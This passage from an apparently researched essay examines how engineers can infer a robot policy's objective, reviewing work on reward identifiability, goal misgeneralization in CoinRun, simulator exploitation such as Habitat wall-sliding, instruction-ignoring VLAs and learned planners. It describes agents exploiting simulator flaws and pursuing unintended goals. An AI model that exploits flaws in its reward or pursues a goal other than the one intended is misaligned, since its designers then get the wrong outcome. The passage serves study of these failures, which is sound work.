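without changing the best policy, where s′ is the state that follows s. The progress term in the Rubik's cube reward nearly has this form. If Φ is minus the distance to the subgoal, the added reward is the old distance minus γ times the new one, which differs from the engineers' term only in the discount. An ideal policy would therefore turn the cube in almost the same way whether the reward included progress or only arrival, and watching it would not reveal which.

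*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that rewards for transitions that can't happen in an environment can take any value without affecting behavior there. If a simulated tracker is never wrong, there could be a huge reward or a huge penalty for the tracker showing the block in place while the block is on the floor, and the trained policy would be the same. On real hardware such events can happen, so rewards that were equivalent in the simulator may favor different actions. A trial in which the tracker works properly never reaches the states where the rewards differ.

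Skalse and colleagues also argue that ambiguity is harmless if all the compatible rewards lead to the same result in the intended use. For an arm used only in a factory cell with a reliable tracker, it may not matter whether its objective is about the block or the tracker's estimate of it.

### Competence and preference trade off

Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what happens without this assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all its mistakes:

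p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. One example is the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. So a robot that always stacks blocks might have the goal of stacking them and be competent at it, or it might have the goal of avoiding stacks and be extremely bad at it.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They then consider three explanations that nobody would accept:

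- The agent has no preferences, and its planner simply outputs π.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The signs of the rewards are reversed, and the agent always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these is easy to construct from any other explanation: run the planner on the reward to get π, then add a few lines of code. None of them can be much longer than the simplest possible explanation, so a preference for simplicity doesn't exclude them. Nor does it exclude a sensible explanation with both the planner and the reward reversed, since that takes only a couple of minus signs.

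The argument requires a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in any ordinary one. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation of a human being is much longer than the absurd ones because human biases take a lot of detail to describe. This second argument may not apply to a stacking arm. But even if "wants the block on the target and is good at it" were the shortest explanation of the arm's behavior, "wants the block off the target and is bad at it" would be almost as short.

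They conclude that inferring an agent's preferences requires normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as roughly rational or as a plausible goal. Observing the same agent for longer can't supply these. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake.

### What experiments and engineering knowledge add

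Experiments can resolve part of the ambiguity. Amin and Singh prove that if an experimenter can choose how every action moves an optimal agent between states, they can recover the agent's rewards, though not their scale, as long as the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

1. Offer the agent choices between pairs of states until its best and worst states are known.
2. For each remaining state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble, which leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α.
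3. Adjust α until the agent is indifferent. The reward for the state is then α times the worst reward plus 1 − α times the best.

The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Without this freedom, the task is much harder. On a grid of 100 squares with a maximum reward of 10, the best method using a single maze still misjudged the reward of some squares by more than 5.

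Amin and Singh assume an agent that has an optimal policy for every new maze. Robots violate this assumption because a frozen policy carries the habits it learned in the simulator into each new test. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list perfect generalization among the strong assumptions behind such experiments and doubt that language model agents satisfy them.

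Tests by Arghal and colleagues show how careful controls can help. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which doesn't change the task's difficulty, made no significant difference to the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every trial. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. It might have acquired a goal of collecting keys, or it might have mistakenly expected to need one, since the prompt explained what keys do. The researchers also trained probes on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of its position and the goal. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. Comparing an agent's actions with its own map makes it easier to distinguish a mistaken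 belief from an unintended goal.

Engineers know much more about a robot than an observer knows about a stranger. They know that a policy that receives no tracker data cannot have an objective about the tracker's output. They also know that training strengthened behavior that put blocks on targets. It would be strange for such training to produce both an aversion to stacks and a planner that always picks the worst action for its goal, although Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem permits it. This knowledge serves the same purpose as a normative assumption, and it comes from the robot's construction instead of its behavior.

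Useful inferences are possible with much less. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how researchers inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on those preferences improved route quality by 16–24%. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) presents a system that infers agents' beliefs and goals from their movement. The system assumes that each agent takes roughly the shortest path to a single goal from a fixed list, so the inference would fail if routes were strongly irrational.

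Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measures of goal-directedness depend so heavily on assumptions that none can be objective. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and argue that looking inside the system faces the same difficulty. They are probably right that no finite set of tests can settle every such distinction. But an experiment can show whether the arm moves the block or the marker, and the result could rule out some candidate goals even if many remain.

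### Failed transfer is ambiguous too

If success reveals little about a policy's goals, failure might reveal more, particularly when the policy has learned to exploit its simulator. The best-documented case is in *Sim2Real Predictivity* by Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019). They trained nine navigation agents in the Habitat simulator to reach a point given by its distance and direction. They then tested the agents both on a wheeled LoCoBot robot in a lab and in a 3D scan of the same lab, with 810 runs in all. An agent succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of the goal.

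Under the settings of a 2019 navigation competition, all but one of the agents succeeded in nearly every simulated run, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. One cause was that agents in the Habitat simulator slid along walls they hit instead of stopping. They had learned to push into walls and slide around corners, and the simulator measured each slide as a straight line, even if that line passed through the wall. The real robot stopped when its bumper touched something. Disabling sliding in the test simulator raised the correlation to 0.844.

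Kadian and colleagues write that policies of this kind fail disastrously on the real robot, but the average scores they report are less extreme. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines success with the directness of the route, the three agents trained with sliding scored 0.58 to 0.64 in reality, and the six trained without it scored 0.33 to 0.74. The comparison is confounded because those six had also trained with random errors in their movements. Still, the scores show that a policy can learn in a simulator with a serious flaw and do reasonably well on the real robot. A chance of passing as low as the 0.10 in the worked example is therefore appropriate only for a policy that can't succeed without the artifact.

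Suppose one of these agents gets stuck against a real wall. It may have no objective, only a learned tendency to push forward near corners. Its objective may be to reach the goal point, but it falsely expects walls to be slippery. Or its objective may be to minimize distance as Habitat measured it. The robot would get stuck in all three cases. An observer who assumed the robot was acting optimally would draw a fourth conclusion, that its objective was to stand against the wall.

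Roboticists often call the sliding cheating. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), for example, turned it off so that agents could not cheat in simulation. The word makes sense given what the designers intended, but it isn't evidence that the agent has a rival goal, because the simulator allowed sliding and training rewarded the result. The robot's behavior after the collision would be more informative. An agent that backs away and takes a wider route is at least not committed to sliding, while one that keeps pushing may be unable to learn that the wall won't give way.

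## Do capable robots pursue the goal they were given?

The first experiments to test rival goals used agents in video games. In 2026, several groups ran similar experiments on robot arms that take written instructions, and the arms often performed the wrong task competently.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to play CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places instead, the agents still coped with the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

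Langosco and colleagues say a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward in new conditions but still acts as if it were pursuing some goal. They make the second condition precise with a comparison from Orseau and colleagues, which requires the agent models to give the policy's behavior in the new conditions a higher probability, on average, than the device models do. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that kept going to the goal's old location was an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random anywhere else. The calculation is impractical for large environments, so in CoinRun they based the diagnosis on the agents' visible behavior.

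The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the end. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomization reduced it further. Domain randomization can have the same problem. If engineers change the friction, lighting and textures in every episode but always put the target in the same corner, a policy that goes to that corner earns full reward.

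Even the agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed the coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible. The coin apparently influenced them somewhat, though much less than the end of the level did.

The training algorithm used an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which predicts future reward, like the value network OpenAI used for the cube-turning hand. Across 950 images, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference. Langosco and colleagues then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's prediction was typically highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, but the agent kept running right and went through all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall, while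 the actor had learned to move right. Since only the actor runs after training, inspecting the critic to find out a deployed robot's goal could give the wrong answer.

In another experiment, an agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow line in a maze. Nothing in the reward favored color over shape, so the right goal could have been either yellow objects or lines. When the agent later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

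### Could the agent have done what its designers intended?

An agent might also run past a coin because it can't recognize coins in unfamiliar places. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposed a stricter definition that excludes such cases. The system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions, and its behavior must fit some other goal. The paper counts a system as capable of a task if slight tuning, such as a different prompt or a little extra training, would make it do the task well. The definition does not require the system to represent either goal internally.

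Shah and colleagues' main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world that earns reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and was penalized repeatedly. Its inputs included its past reward, so it had the information it needed to detect the problem. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a failure of capability.

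It is unclear whether the CoinRun agents meet the stricter definition. Training other agents on more varied levels worked as a remedy, but that doesn't show that a little tuning would have been enough for the original ones. There is now better evidence on this point for robots.

### When the scene gives away the instruction

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Engineers usually start from a model already trained on images and text, then train it on recorded demonstrations of robot tasks. The VLAs in the following tests therefore learned by imitating the demonstrated actions, without a reward function to score the outcome.

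People who record demonstrations tend to repeat one task many times in one scene, so a policy can often work out the task from the image alone. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the problem as an inequality:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here ℓ is the instruction, a the action and v the camera view. The left side is how much information the instruction and the action carry about each other once the view is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction given the view. If two instructions are equally common in a scene, this uncertainty is one bit. If every scene comes with only one instruction, it is zero, and a policy cannot learn to use the words from the demonstrations.

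Lian and colleagues trained a robot policy without any instructions and compared it with a policy of the same design that trained and ran with them. In 24 simulated tabletop tasks, with 50 trials each, the policy without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and the one with them 47.8%. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. On LIBERO-Object, the part where each scene has its own task, the policy without instructions scored 99.6% and the one with them 98.8%. On LIBERO-Goal, where several tasks share a scene, the policy without instructions scored 9.8% and the one with them 97.4%.

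These results show that a policy can do well on many standard tasks without instructions, but they don't show that ordinary VLAs ignore their instructions. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by withholding instructions from policies trained with them. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for its earlier version, π0. All three evidently relied on the instructions to some extent, but two of them still did the right task more than half the time without them.

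### New instructions in old scenes

Fang and colleagues also built LIBERO-CF, which pairs familiar LIBERO scenes with new instructions that the robot could physically carry out. They ran each policy 50 times on each of the 50 simulated tasks, and recorded whether the arm followed the instruction and whether it did the scene's original task instead.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, made a smaller change, replacing only the name of the object to pick up, for example asking for the milk instead of the ketchup. The scene and the robot's starting position stayed the same, and the new object was always visible and within reach. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, in LIBERO-Object scenes, along with two policies that had also learned to predict future camera images, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. They then tested the two VLAs on real robots in six scenes.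 The hardware percentages correspond to 120 trials per model.

| Test | Policy | Completed the requested task | Completed the original task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, Fang and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| | π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| | π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| | X-VLA | 13.8% | 39.3% |
| Simulated, Jiang and colleagues | π0.5 | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 0.5% | 90.9% |
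| | FastWAM | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| | LingBot-VA | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Hardware, Jiang and colleagues | π0.5 | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 3.3% | 90.8% |

On real hardware, GR00T N1.7 picked up an object in more than nine trials out of ten, but nearly always the wrong one. Learning to predict images did not help the other two policies choose the right object. A success rate for the requested task alone would make all three policies look less competent than they are.

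Fang and colleagues also ran hardware tests. They trained π0.5 on 20 human demonstrations of one task in each scene and, in most scenes, a single demonstration of each of two alternatives. They then gave each instruction ten times, varying the positions of the objects. One scene had three identical cups, and the task with 20 demonstrations was to pick up the middle one. When told to pick up the left cup, the arm went for the middle cup in eight trials and picked it up in all eight. When told to pick up the right cup, it did the same in seven trials. The policy did much better with soft drink cans. It reached for the Sprite in all ten trials that called for it, although most of its training demonstrations had been with Coke.

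The policy made a similar error on longer tasks. It had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, and it often added the banana even when instructed to put only the apple there.

The problem also occurs in other models. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested one of Google's robot policies in computer-generated video. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy headed for a banana, a more familiar object.

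### What happens to the words?

The policies do respond to language. Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence built from word lists, which could be something like "Find the rusty umbrella and bring it to the volcano." On LIBERO-Object, this reduced π0.5's success at the original task from 98.2% to 64.9%, while replacing only the nouns with random ones reduced it to just 96.6%. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene alone doesn't determine the task, the unrelated sentences reduced success from 98.0% to 11.7%.

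Results were similar when the scenes varied more. In a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks with randomized textures, lighting, clutter and camera positions, the four policies completed between 39% and 49% of the original tasks when given an unrelated sentence as the instruction. Changing how a scene looks doesn't force a policy to use the instruction if the objects still indicate the task.

Jiang and colleagues then trained probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to predict which object the instruction named. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, even though the policies rarely picked up that object. This accuracy is not very surprising, because the probes used the network's activity at the positions of the instruction's words, which included the object's name. The result shows that the network had not lost the name entirely, but it leaves open whether the network had linked the name to the right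 object in the image. In one illustrated case, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but both the network's attention for the object's name and the gripper stayed on the tomato sauce.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the networks before and after training on the robot tasks. Before training, the activity for an instruction depended mainly on which object the instruction named. Afterward, it depended more on which scene the robot was in. They say this change is consistent with the failure but doesn't establish its cause.

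### Arms that go to the usual place

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found a different shortcut: the policy follows the instruction but not the camera. They tested six VLAs in simulated LIBERO-Object scenes. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, kept the instruction the same, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six policies almost always went to where the requested object had been in training and closed on whatever was there now. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials and usually went to the old position in the rest.

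In that test, the requested object's old place was also where the scene's original task would have sent the arm. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test with the same scene but a request for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still sent the arm to the location of the original task. The three π models (π0, π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5) changed the arm's destination in response to the instruction, but sent it to where the newly requested object had been in that object's own training scenes instead of to the object in view.

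This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 mostly stuck with the original object. One possible explanation is that they recorded which object the arm went for, not whether it was heading for a remembered place. If the milk's usual place in training was where the ketchup now stood, an arm heading for that place would have picked up the ketchup, and they would have counted this as sticking with the original task.

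Zhang and colleagues also investigated why π0.5 sometimes reached the moved object. After they moved a wine bottle, 30% of π0.5's attention for the bottle's name fell on the new position, up from 0%. The attention in π0 and π0-FAST did not follow the bottle. So π0.5 often had the right location available but still sent the arm elsewhere.

The instruction can affect π0.5's movements by two routes. It can enter the parts of the network that process the image, whose output is then used to produce movements, or it can directly enter the parts that produce movements. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn across 200 trials with moved objects. They used a stricter count that excluded cases where the arm might have reached the moved object only because the object was in another task's usual place.

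| Condition | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| Normal network | 29 of 200 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 of 200 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 of 200 |

The route through the image was therefore already helping the arm find the moved object, while the direct route was pulling the arm toward the object's old place. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials. When every object is in its usual place, finding the object and remembering its location lead to the same movement, so training does little to favor one over the other.

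### How well do the fixes work?

The remedy that Fang and colleagues propose runs two versions of the policy side by side, one with the instruction and one without, and exaggerates the difference between the movements they produce:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

With ω = 1.5, the combined movement goes 1.5 times as far in the direction that the instruction suggests. On LIBERO-CF, this raised π0.5's success from 13.2% to 16.8%. A second variant, which used a separately trained policy as the version without instructions, raised it to 21.7%. On hardware, the second variant raised success by 17.2 percentage points on average. It helped little with the three cups, where the arm still went for the middle cup in seven of the ten trials that called for the left cup and five of the ten that called for the right.

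A couple of extra demonstrations helped more. Fang and colleagues took four of the less practiced hardware tasks and gave π0.5 zero, one or two demonstrations of each, alongside 20 of the main task. It succeeded in 3, 8 and 22 of 40 trials, respectively, and in 8, 20 and 30 when they also applied their correction. As in CoinRun, a few examples in which the shortcut fails made a large difference.

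Exaggerating the effect of the whole instruction can also backfire, because it strengthens the pull toward remembered places. When Zhang and colleagues moved a can of alphabet soup, π0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 trials, but with the correction from Fang and colleagues it did so in only five. Their own method treats the two routes separately:

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

The network builds each movement through a series of small adjustments, and v is the adjustment it would normally make. The contribution of the route through the image is v_g, and that of the direct route is v_d. With a = 5 and b = 1, the method strengthens v_g and removes v_d.

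In simulated LIBERO-Object scenes with moved objects, this raised π0.5's success from 16.6% to 40.8%, but it lowered success on the standard LIBERO tasks by 1.5 percentage points. The arm went from never reaching a moved carton of milk to reaching it in 46 of 50 trials, but it got no better at finding the BBQ sauce, apparently because the network had never properly linked that name to the right bottle. The arm reached only half of the objects moved more than 30 cm.

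Lian and colleagues instead change the training with LangForce, a method that favors actions that reveal more about the instruction than the image alone does. It raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% on four simulated tasks that looked quite different from the training data. On a real arm that had learned from 100 demonstrations with each of four vegetables, success rose from 71 to 97 out of 120 trials. These are overall success rates, so some of the gain may come from better grasping.

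These methods all help, but none makes a policy follow new instructions reliably. The results may be partly out of date, since π0.5 is a 2025 model and its developer has since released π0.7, which none of these studies tested.

### Goals, language or perception?

Some of the failures are plainly perceptual. *APT* (2026) found that π0.5, running on a real robot, often picked the wrong object when two had similar colors, such as a grape and an eggplant. The robot may be trying to pick the right object but misidentifying it. The failures with the BBQ sauce are probably similar.

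The three-cup result is harder to explain this way, because the cups were identical and the arm did not need to recognize anything unusual. Across the 20 trials, it picked the middle cup 15 times, the correct outer cup five times, and the wrong outer cup never. If the policy had not learned what "left" and "right" mean, one would expect it to pick the wrong outer cup at least sometimes. It seems more likely that it had partly learned the words but also had a strong tendency to pick the middle cup.

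Fang and colleagues have better evidence that the policies could have done what they were told. They removed the object used in each scene's original task and repeated the same new instructions. Average success for three policies rose from 20% to 40%, with no change to the networks. Where removing the object led to success, the policy had the skill and understood enough of the instruction to use it, but the familiar object had diverted it. That is close to what Shah and colleagues require for goal misgeneralization. Distraction doesn't explain every failure, since the policies still failed 60% of the time with the object gone.

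Whether the familiar task counts as the robot's goal depends on the definition. Shah and colleagues require only that the behavior fit the goal, and picking up the original object in 91% of hardware trials meets that standard. Langosco and colleagues require that a goal predict the robot's movements better than a simple rule does. The rule "close the gripper where the soup used to be" describes many of the failures with moved objects very well, without assuming that the robot has the soup as a goal. An arm that finds the middle cup in varying positions is a somewhat better candidate for having a goal.

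These robots have something like an internal objective, if an objective is whatever makes a system's competence serve one outcome rather than another. In the failures, the instruction specified one outcome, but an association in the network between scene and task selected another. In a sense, these failures are better evidence of an internal objective than the successes, because a robot that always obeyed could be getting its goals entirely from outside. But the association may be purely reactive. These experiments don't show that the policies compare predicted outcomes with a represented goal.

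### What about policies trained in simulation?

None of these experiments tests sim-to-real transfer. The CoinRun agents learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator and were tested only there. The LIBERO policies learned from demonstrations and ran in simulation. The policies on real arms had trained on real demonstrations of the tasks, so the similar failures in simulation and on hardware don't show that a wrong goal transferred from one to the other.

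The training method also limits how far the results apply. Imitation gives a policy no separate signal that it has picked up the wrong object, whereas reinforcement learning can if the goal varies independently of the scene. For example, the random turns and flips in the cube hand's training left at least one bit of uncertainty about the subgoal whenever the faces were aligned, so a policy that ignored its goal input would have constantly lost reward. A policy trained this way would probably follow commands much better than the VLAs do. CoinRun shows that reinforcement learning does not prevent a policy from learning the wrong goal when the intended goal is always in the same place during training.

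Few published hardware tests of simulation-trained policies set one goal against another, and perhaps none do so directly. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid on 800 simulated demonstrations, and it succeeded in 69 of 100 hardware trials, compared with 23 for a policy trained on 100 real demonstrations. Some of the trials varied the object and the goal, but the reported scores count only successes. In *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework* (2026), a humanoid trained by reinforcement learning in simulation walked up to a real box from various distances and climbed it, leading with whichever leg suited its starting position. This shows flexibility in reaching one outcome, but the test included no second box or misleading cue that could have drawn the robot elsewhere.

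*InstructMove* (2026) provides simulated scenes in which a robot could reasonably pick up any of several objects, and only the instruction determines which is right. Policies trained on this data followed instructions better on real robots, which suggests that simulation can help correct the shortcut of guessing the task from the scene, as well as create it.

The missing test would not be difficult to run. The simulation-trained *MolmoB0T* policy already moves named objects in real kitchens. Experimenters could change only the object named in the instruction and record which object the arm reaches for, even if it then drops that object. They could also name an object that isn't there and check that the arm leaves the others alone. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) uses this second check.

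## Does transfer show more when the system plans?

Researchers who test which object a robot arm reaches for have to infer its objective from its behavior, because nobody knows which part of the policy, if any, selects the outcome. Engineers build a planning robot with one component that predicts the results of actions and another that scores the predicted results, so they can examine the objective directly.

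The part of a planner that makes predictions is called a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use this term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. For a planner, a world model is anything that predicts what happens next from the current state and a possible action.

### How a planning robot chooses an action

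In a classical model-predictive controller, engineers write both components by hand. Take a four-legged robot that should walk at 1 meter per second. Its world model is a set of equations of motion, with masses and leg lengths measured on the actual machine. Its cost function might be

c = (speed − 1)² + 0.01 · effort²

At every step, the controller picks the leg forces with the lowest predicted cost. If someone changes the 1 to 0.5, the robot slows down, even though the world model hasn't changed. The robot has an explicit objective, and we can establish that without a hardware trial.

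Hand-written models have trouble with contact, such as a hand hitting a wall, so Liu, Gao and colleagues trained a world model in simulation and ran it on a Unitree G1 humanoid (*Ego-Vision World Model for Humanoid Contact Planning*, 2025). The robot braces itself against a wall when someone pushes it, blocks a flying ball with its hands, and squats to pass under an arch.

The training data came from a simulated humanoid that moved its hands and changed its body height at random near a ball, a wall or an arch. The system learned to predict what would follow each action, how likely the robot was to fail (for instance by falling), and how much reward to expect. On the real robot, it repeats the following steps 25 times a second.

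1. It compresses the depth image and body readings into a latent state, a short list of numbers that also draws on memory.
2. It generates 1,024 candidate plans, each with four successive hand positions and body heights.
3. The world model predicts the latent states that each plan would lead to.
4. A learned value function Q scores each step. If the predicted probability of failure exceeds 0.9, the values for the rest of that plan become zero.
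5. The planner averages the values in each plan and uses the best plans to search for better ones.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the winning plan, then starts over with a new observation.

The score of a plan is therefore

J = ¼ Σₖ Q(hₖ, ẑₖ, aₖ), for k = 0 to 3

where hₖ is the memory, ẑₖ the predicted latent state and aₖ the action. A separate reactive controller, also trained in simulation, turns the chosen hand positions and body height into joint movements, and a human operator sets the walking speed.

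In one version, a single network learned all three tasks. It gets no instruction specifying the task, so the value function has to infer it from the latent state, for example by scoring blocking highly when a ball is coming. The value function is an identifiable component that scores outcomes, but the outcome it favors depends on the scene, much as the scene often determined which object the instruction-following arms picked up. A perceptual mistake could therefore change which outcome the robot plans for.

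*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a world model that learned from internet video and then from 62 hours of recordings of real robots. It planned the movements of a real arm in an unfamiliar setting when given sub-goals. In *DayDreamer* (2022), four robots learned world models from their own experience without a simulator, and a four-legged one learned to roll over, stand up and walk in an hour. But the method, Dreamer, uses the world model to train a policy on imagined experience, and the policy then acts without searching through plans.

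| System | Source of the world model | Source of the objective | Plans while running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical walking controller | Engineers' equations | Engineers' cost function | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues' humanoid | Simulated random actions | Simulated rewards | Yes |
| *V-JEPA 2* arm | Internet video and real robot data | Sub-goals supplied from outside | Yes |
| *DayDreamer* robots | Experience on the real robots | Rewards in the real world | No |

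Only the humanoid tests whether a learned world model and a learned objective both transfer from simulation.

### Two errors instead of one success rate

With separate components, engineers can measure two kinds of transfer that a success rate mixes together:

model error = average distance between the predicted and the observed next state

objective error = average difference between the learned score and the correct score for a real outcome

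The averages are taken over data from the real robot. To separate the two errors, the second formula has to use outcomes that actually occurred. Otherwise, a bad prediction could make a good scoring component look wrong. Engineers can make this measurement without the planner. They can put a block on the target by hand, then next to it, and check which arrangement scores higher. They can also hold up a photograph of a finished stack and see how it scores.

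The engineers have to choose the criterion that determines the correct score. Gao and colleagues note that estimates of physical quantities don't by themselves establish progress on a task, because progress also depends on the task's history and on what counts as completion.

Latent states also make model error harder to measure. Engineers can compress the next real observation and compare it with the predicted latent state, but the comparison will not show that a detail is missing if the compression discarded it.

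Liu and colleagues describe the real-robot trials qualitatively, reporting, for example, that the humanoid also blocked a box it had not encountered in training. They did not measure either error on hardware. All their numbers come from simulation, where they changed the two components separately. The table gives average rewards, and higher is better.

| Version | Wall | Ball | Arch |
|---|---|---|---|
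| Standard system | 0.0614 | 0.0061 | 0.0157 |
| Different training for the world model | 0.0609 | 0.0039 | −0.0018 |
| Plans scored by predicted rewards instead of Q | 0.0302 | −0.0033 | −0.0211 |

Changing how the system scored plans hurt performance more than changing how the world model learned. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor scores in the last row to the difficulty of predicting rewards when contact is rare and the sensors are noisy. An error in the objective can therefore look like clumsiness, but this is not a case of a robot pursuing a different goal, because every version learned from the same rewards.

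Even the standard value function is a proxy for what the engineers want. It was trained on the rewards that followed random actions, so it estimates how well an action turns out when more random actions follow. Planning only one step ahead with this function gave a reward of −0.0396 on the arch, and Liu and colleagues found that the robot tended to keep its default posture and ignore future contacts.

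### When a better world model makes things worse

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out that a better world model would normally make a planner more competent, but if the planner's reward model is biased, it becomes more competent at reaching the wrong goal.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. A robot pushes a puck that should stop 50 cm away. The reward model learned in a simulator with a misplaced camera, and it gives the highest score to a puck at 60 cm. The distance the puck slides is

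d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its starting speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. The planner chooses the speed that should send the puck 60 cm according to its world model. If the true friction is 0.24 and the world model uses μ̂, the puck stops on average at 60 · μ̂ / 0.24 cm. Suppose that small disturbances scatter the stopping points around this average with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that a puck within 3 cm of a target counts as reaching it.

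| Friction in the world model | Average stopping point | Reaches intended target (50 cm) | Reaches reward model's target (60 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 70 cm | 0% | 1% |
| 0.20 | 50 cm | 68% | 1% |
| 0.22 | 55 cm | 25% | 25% |
| 0.24 (correct) | 60 cm | 1% | 68% |

With friction set to 0.20, the errors in the world model and the objective cancel, and the robot usually does what its designers intended. Correcting the friction removes the model error but leaves the objective off by 10 cm, so the robot reaches the wrong target 68% of the time instead of 1%. Measuring the two errors separately would show this, but engineers who looked only at the success rate on the intended task would conclude that the new world model was worse.

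Errors will not usually cancel this neatly. A robot that starts with friction at 0.28 misses both targets, and correcting the friction makes it reliably hit the wrong one. In either case, better prediction helps the robot reach whatever its reward model scores highest.

Successful transfer can reveal more about a planner's objective than about a reactive policy's. In the example, if the model error on hardware is small and the robot keeps reaching the intended target, the learned objective probably ranks the intended outcome above the others the planner considered. But the objective still scores states of the world model, as in Hibbard's agents, and it may give an even higher score to some state that no plan has reached.

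### Planning inside networks trained without a planner

Most of the transferred policies described so far were built without a planner. Ngo and colleagues argue that a single network could still plan if it learned to represent outcomes and predictions in its weights and activity. The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

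The networks in these studies use a design called DRC, which runs several rounds of computation before each move. They learned by model-free reinforcement learning, so their designers gave them no world model or search procedure. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that to count as planning, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

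Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and some changed when they ran into an obstacle. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate.

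To check that the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long path, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or long route. They changed the network's activity to mark the short way as unused and mark the first step of the long way. With edits to the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. For the box routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

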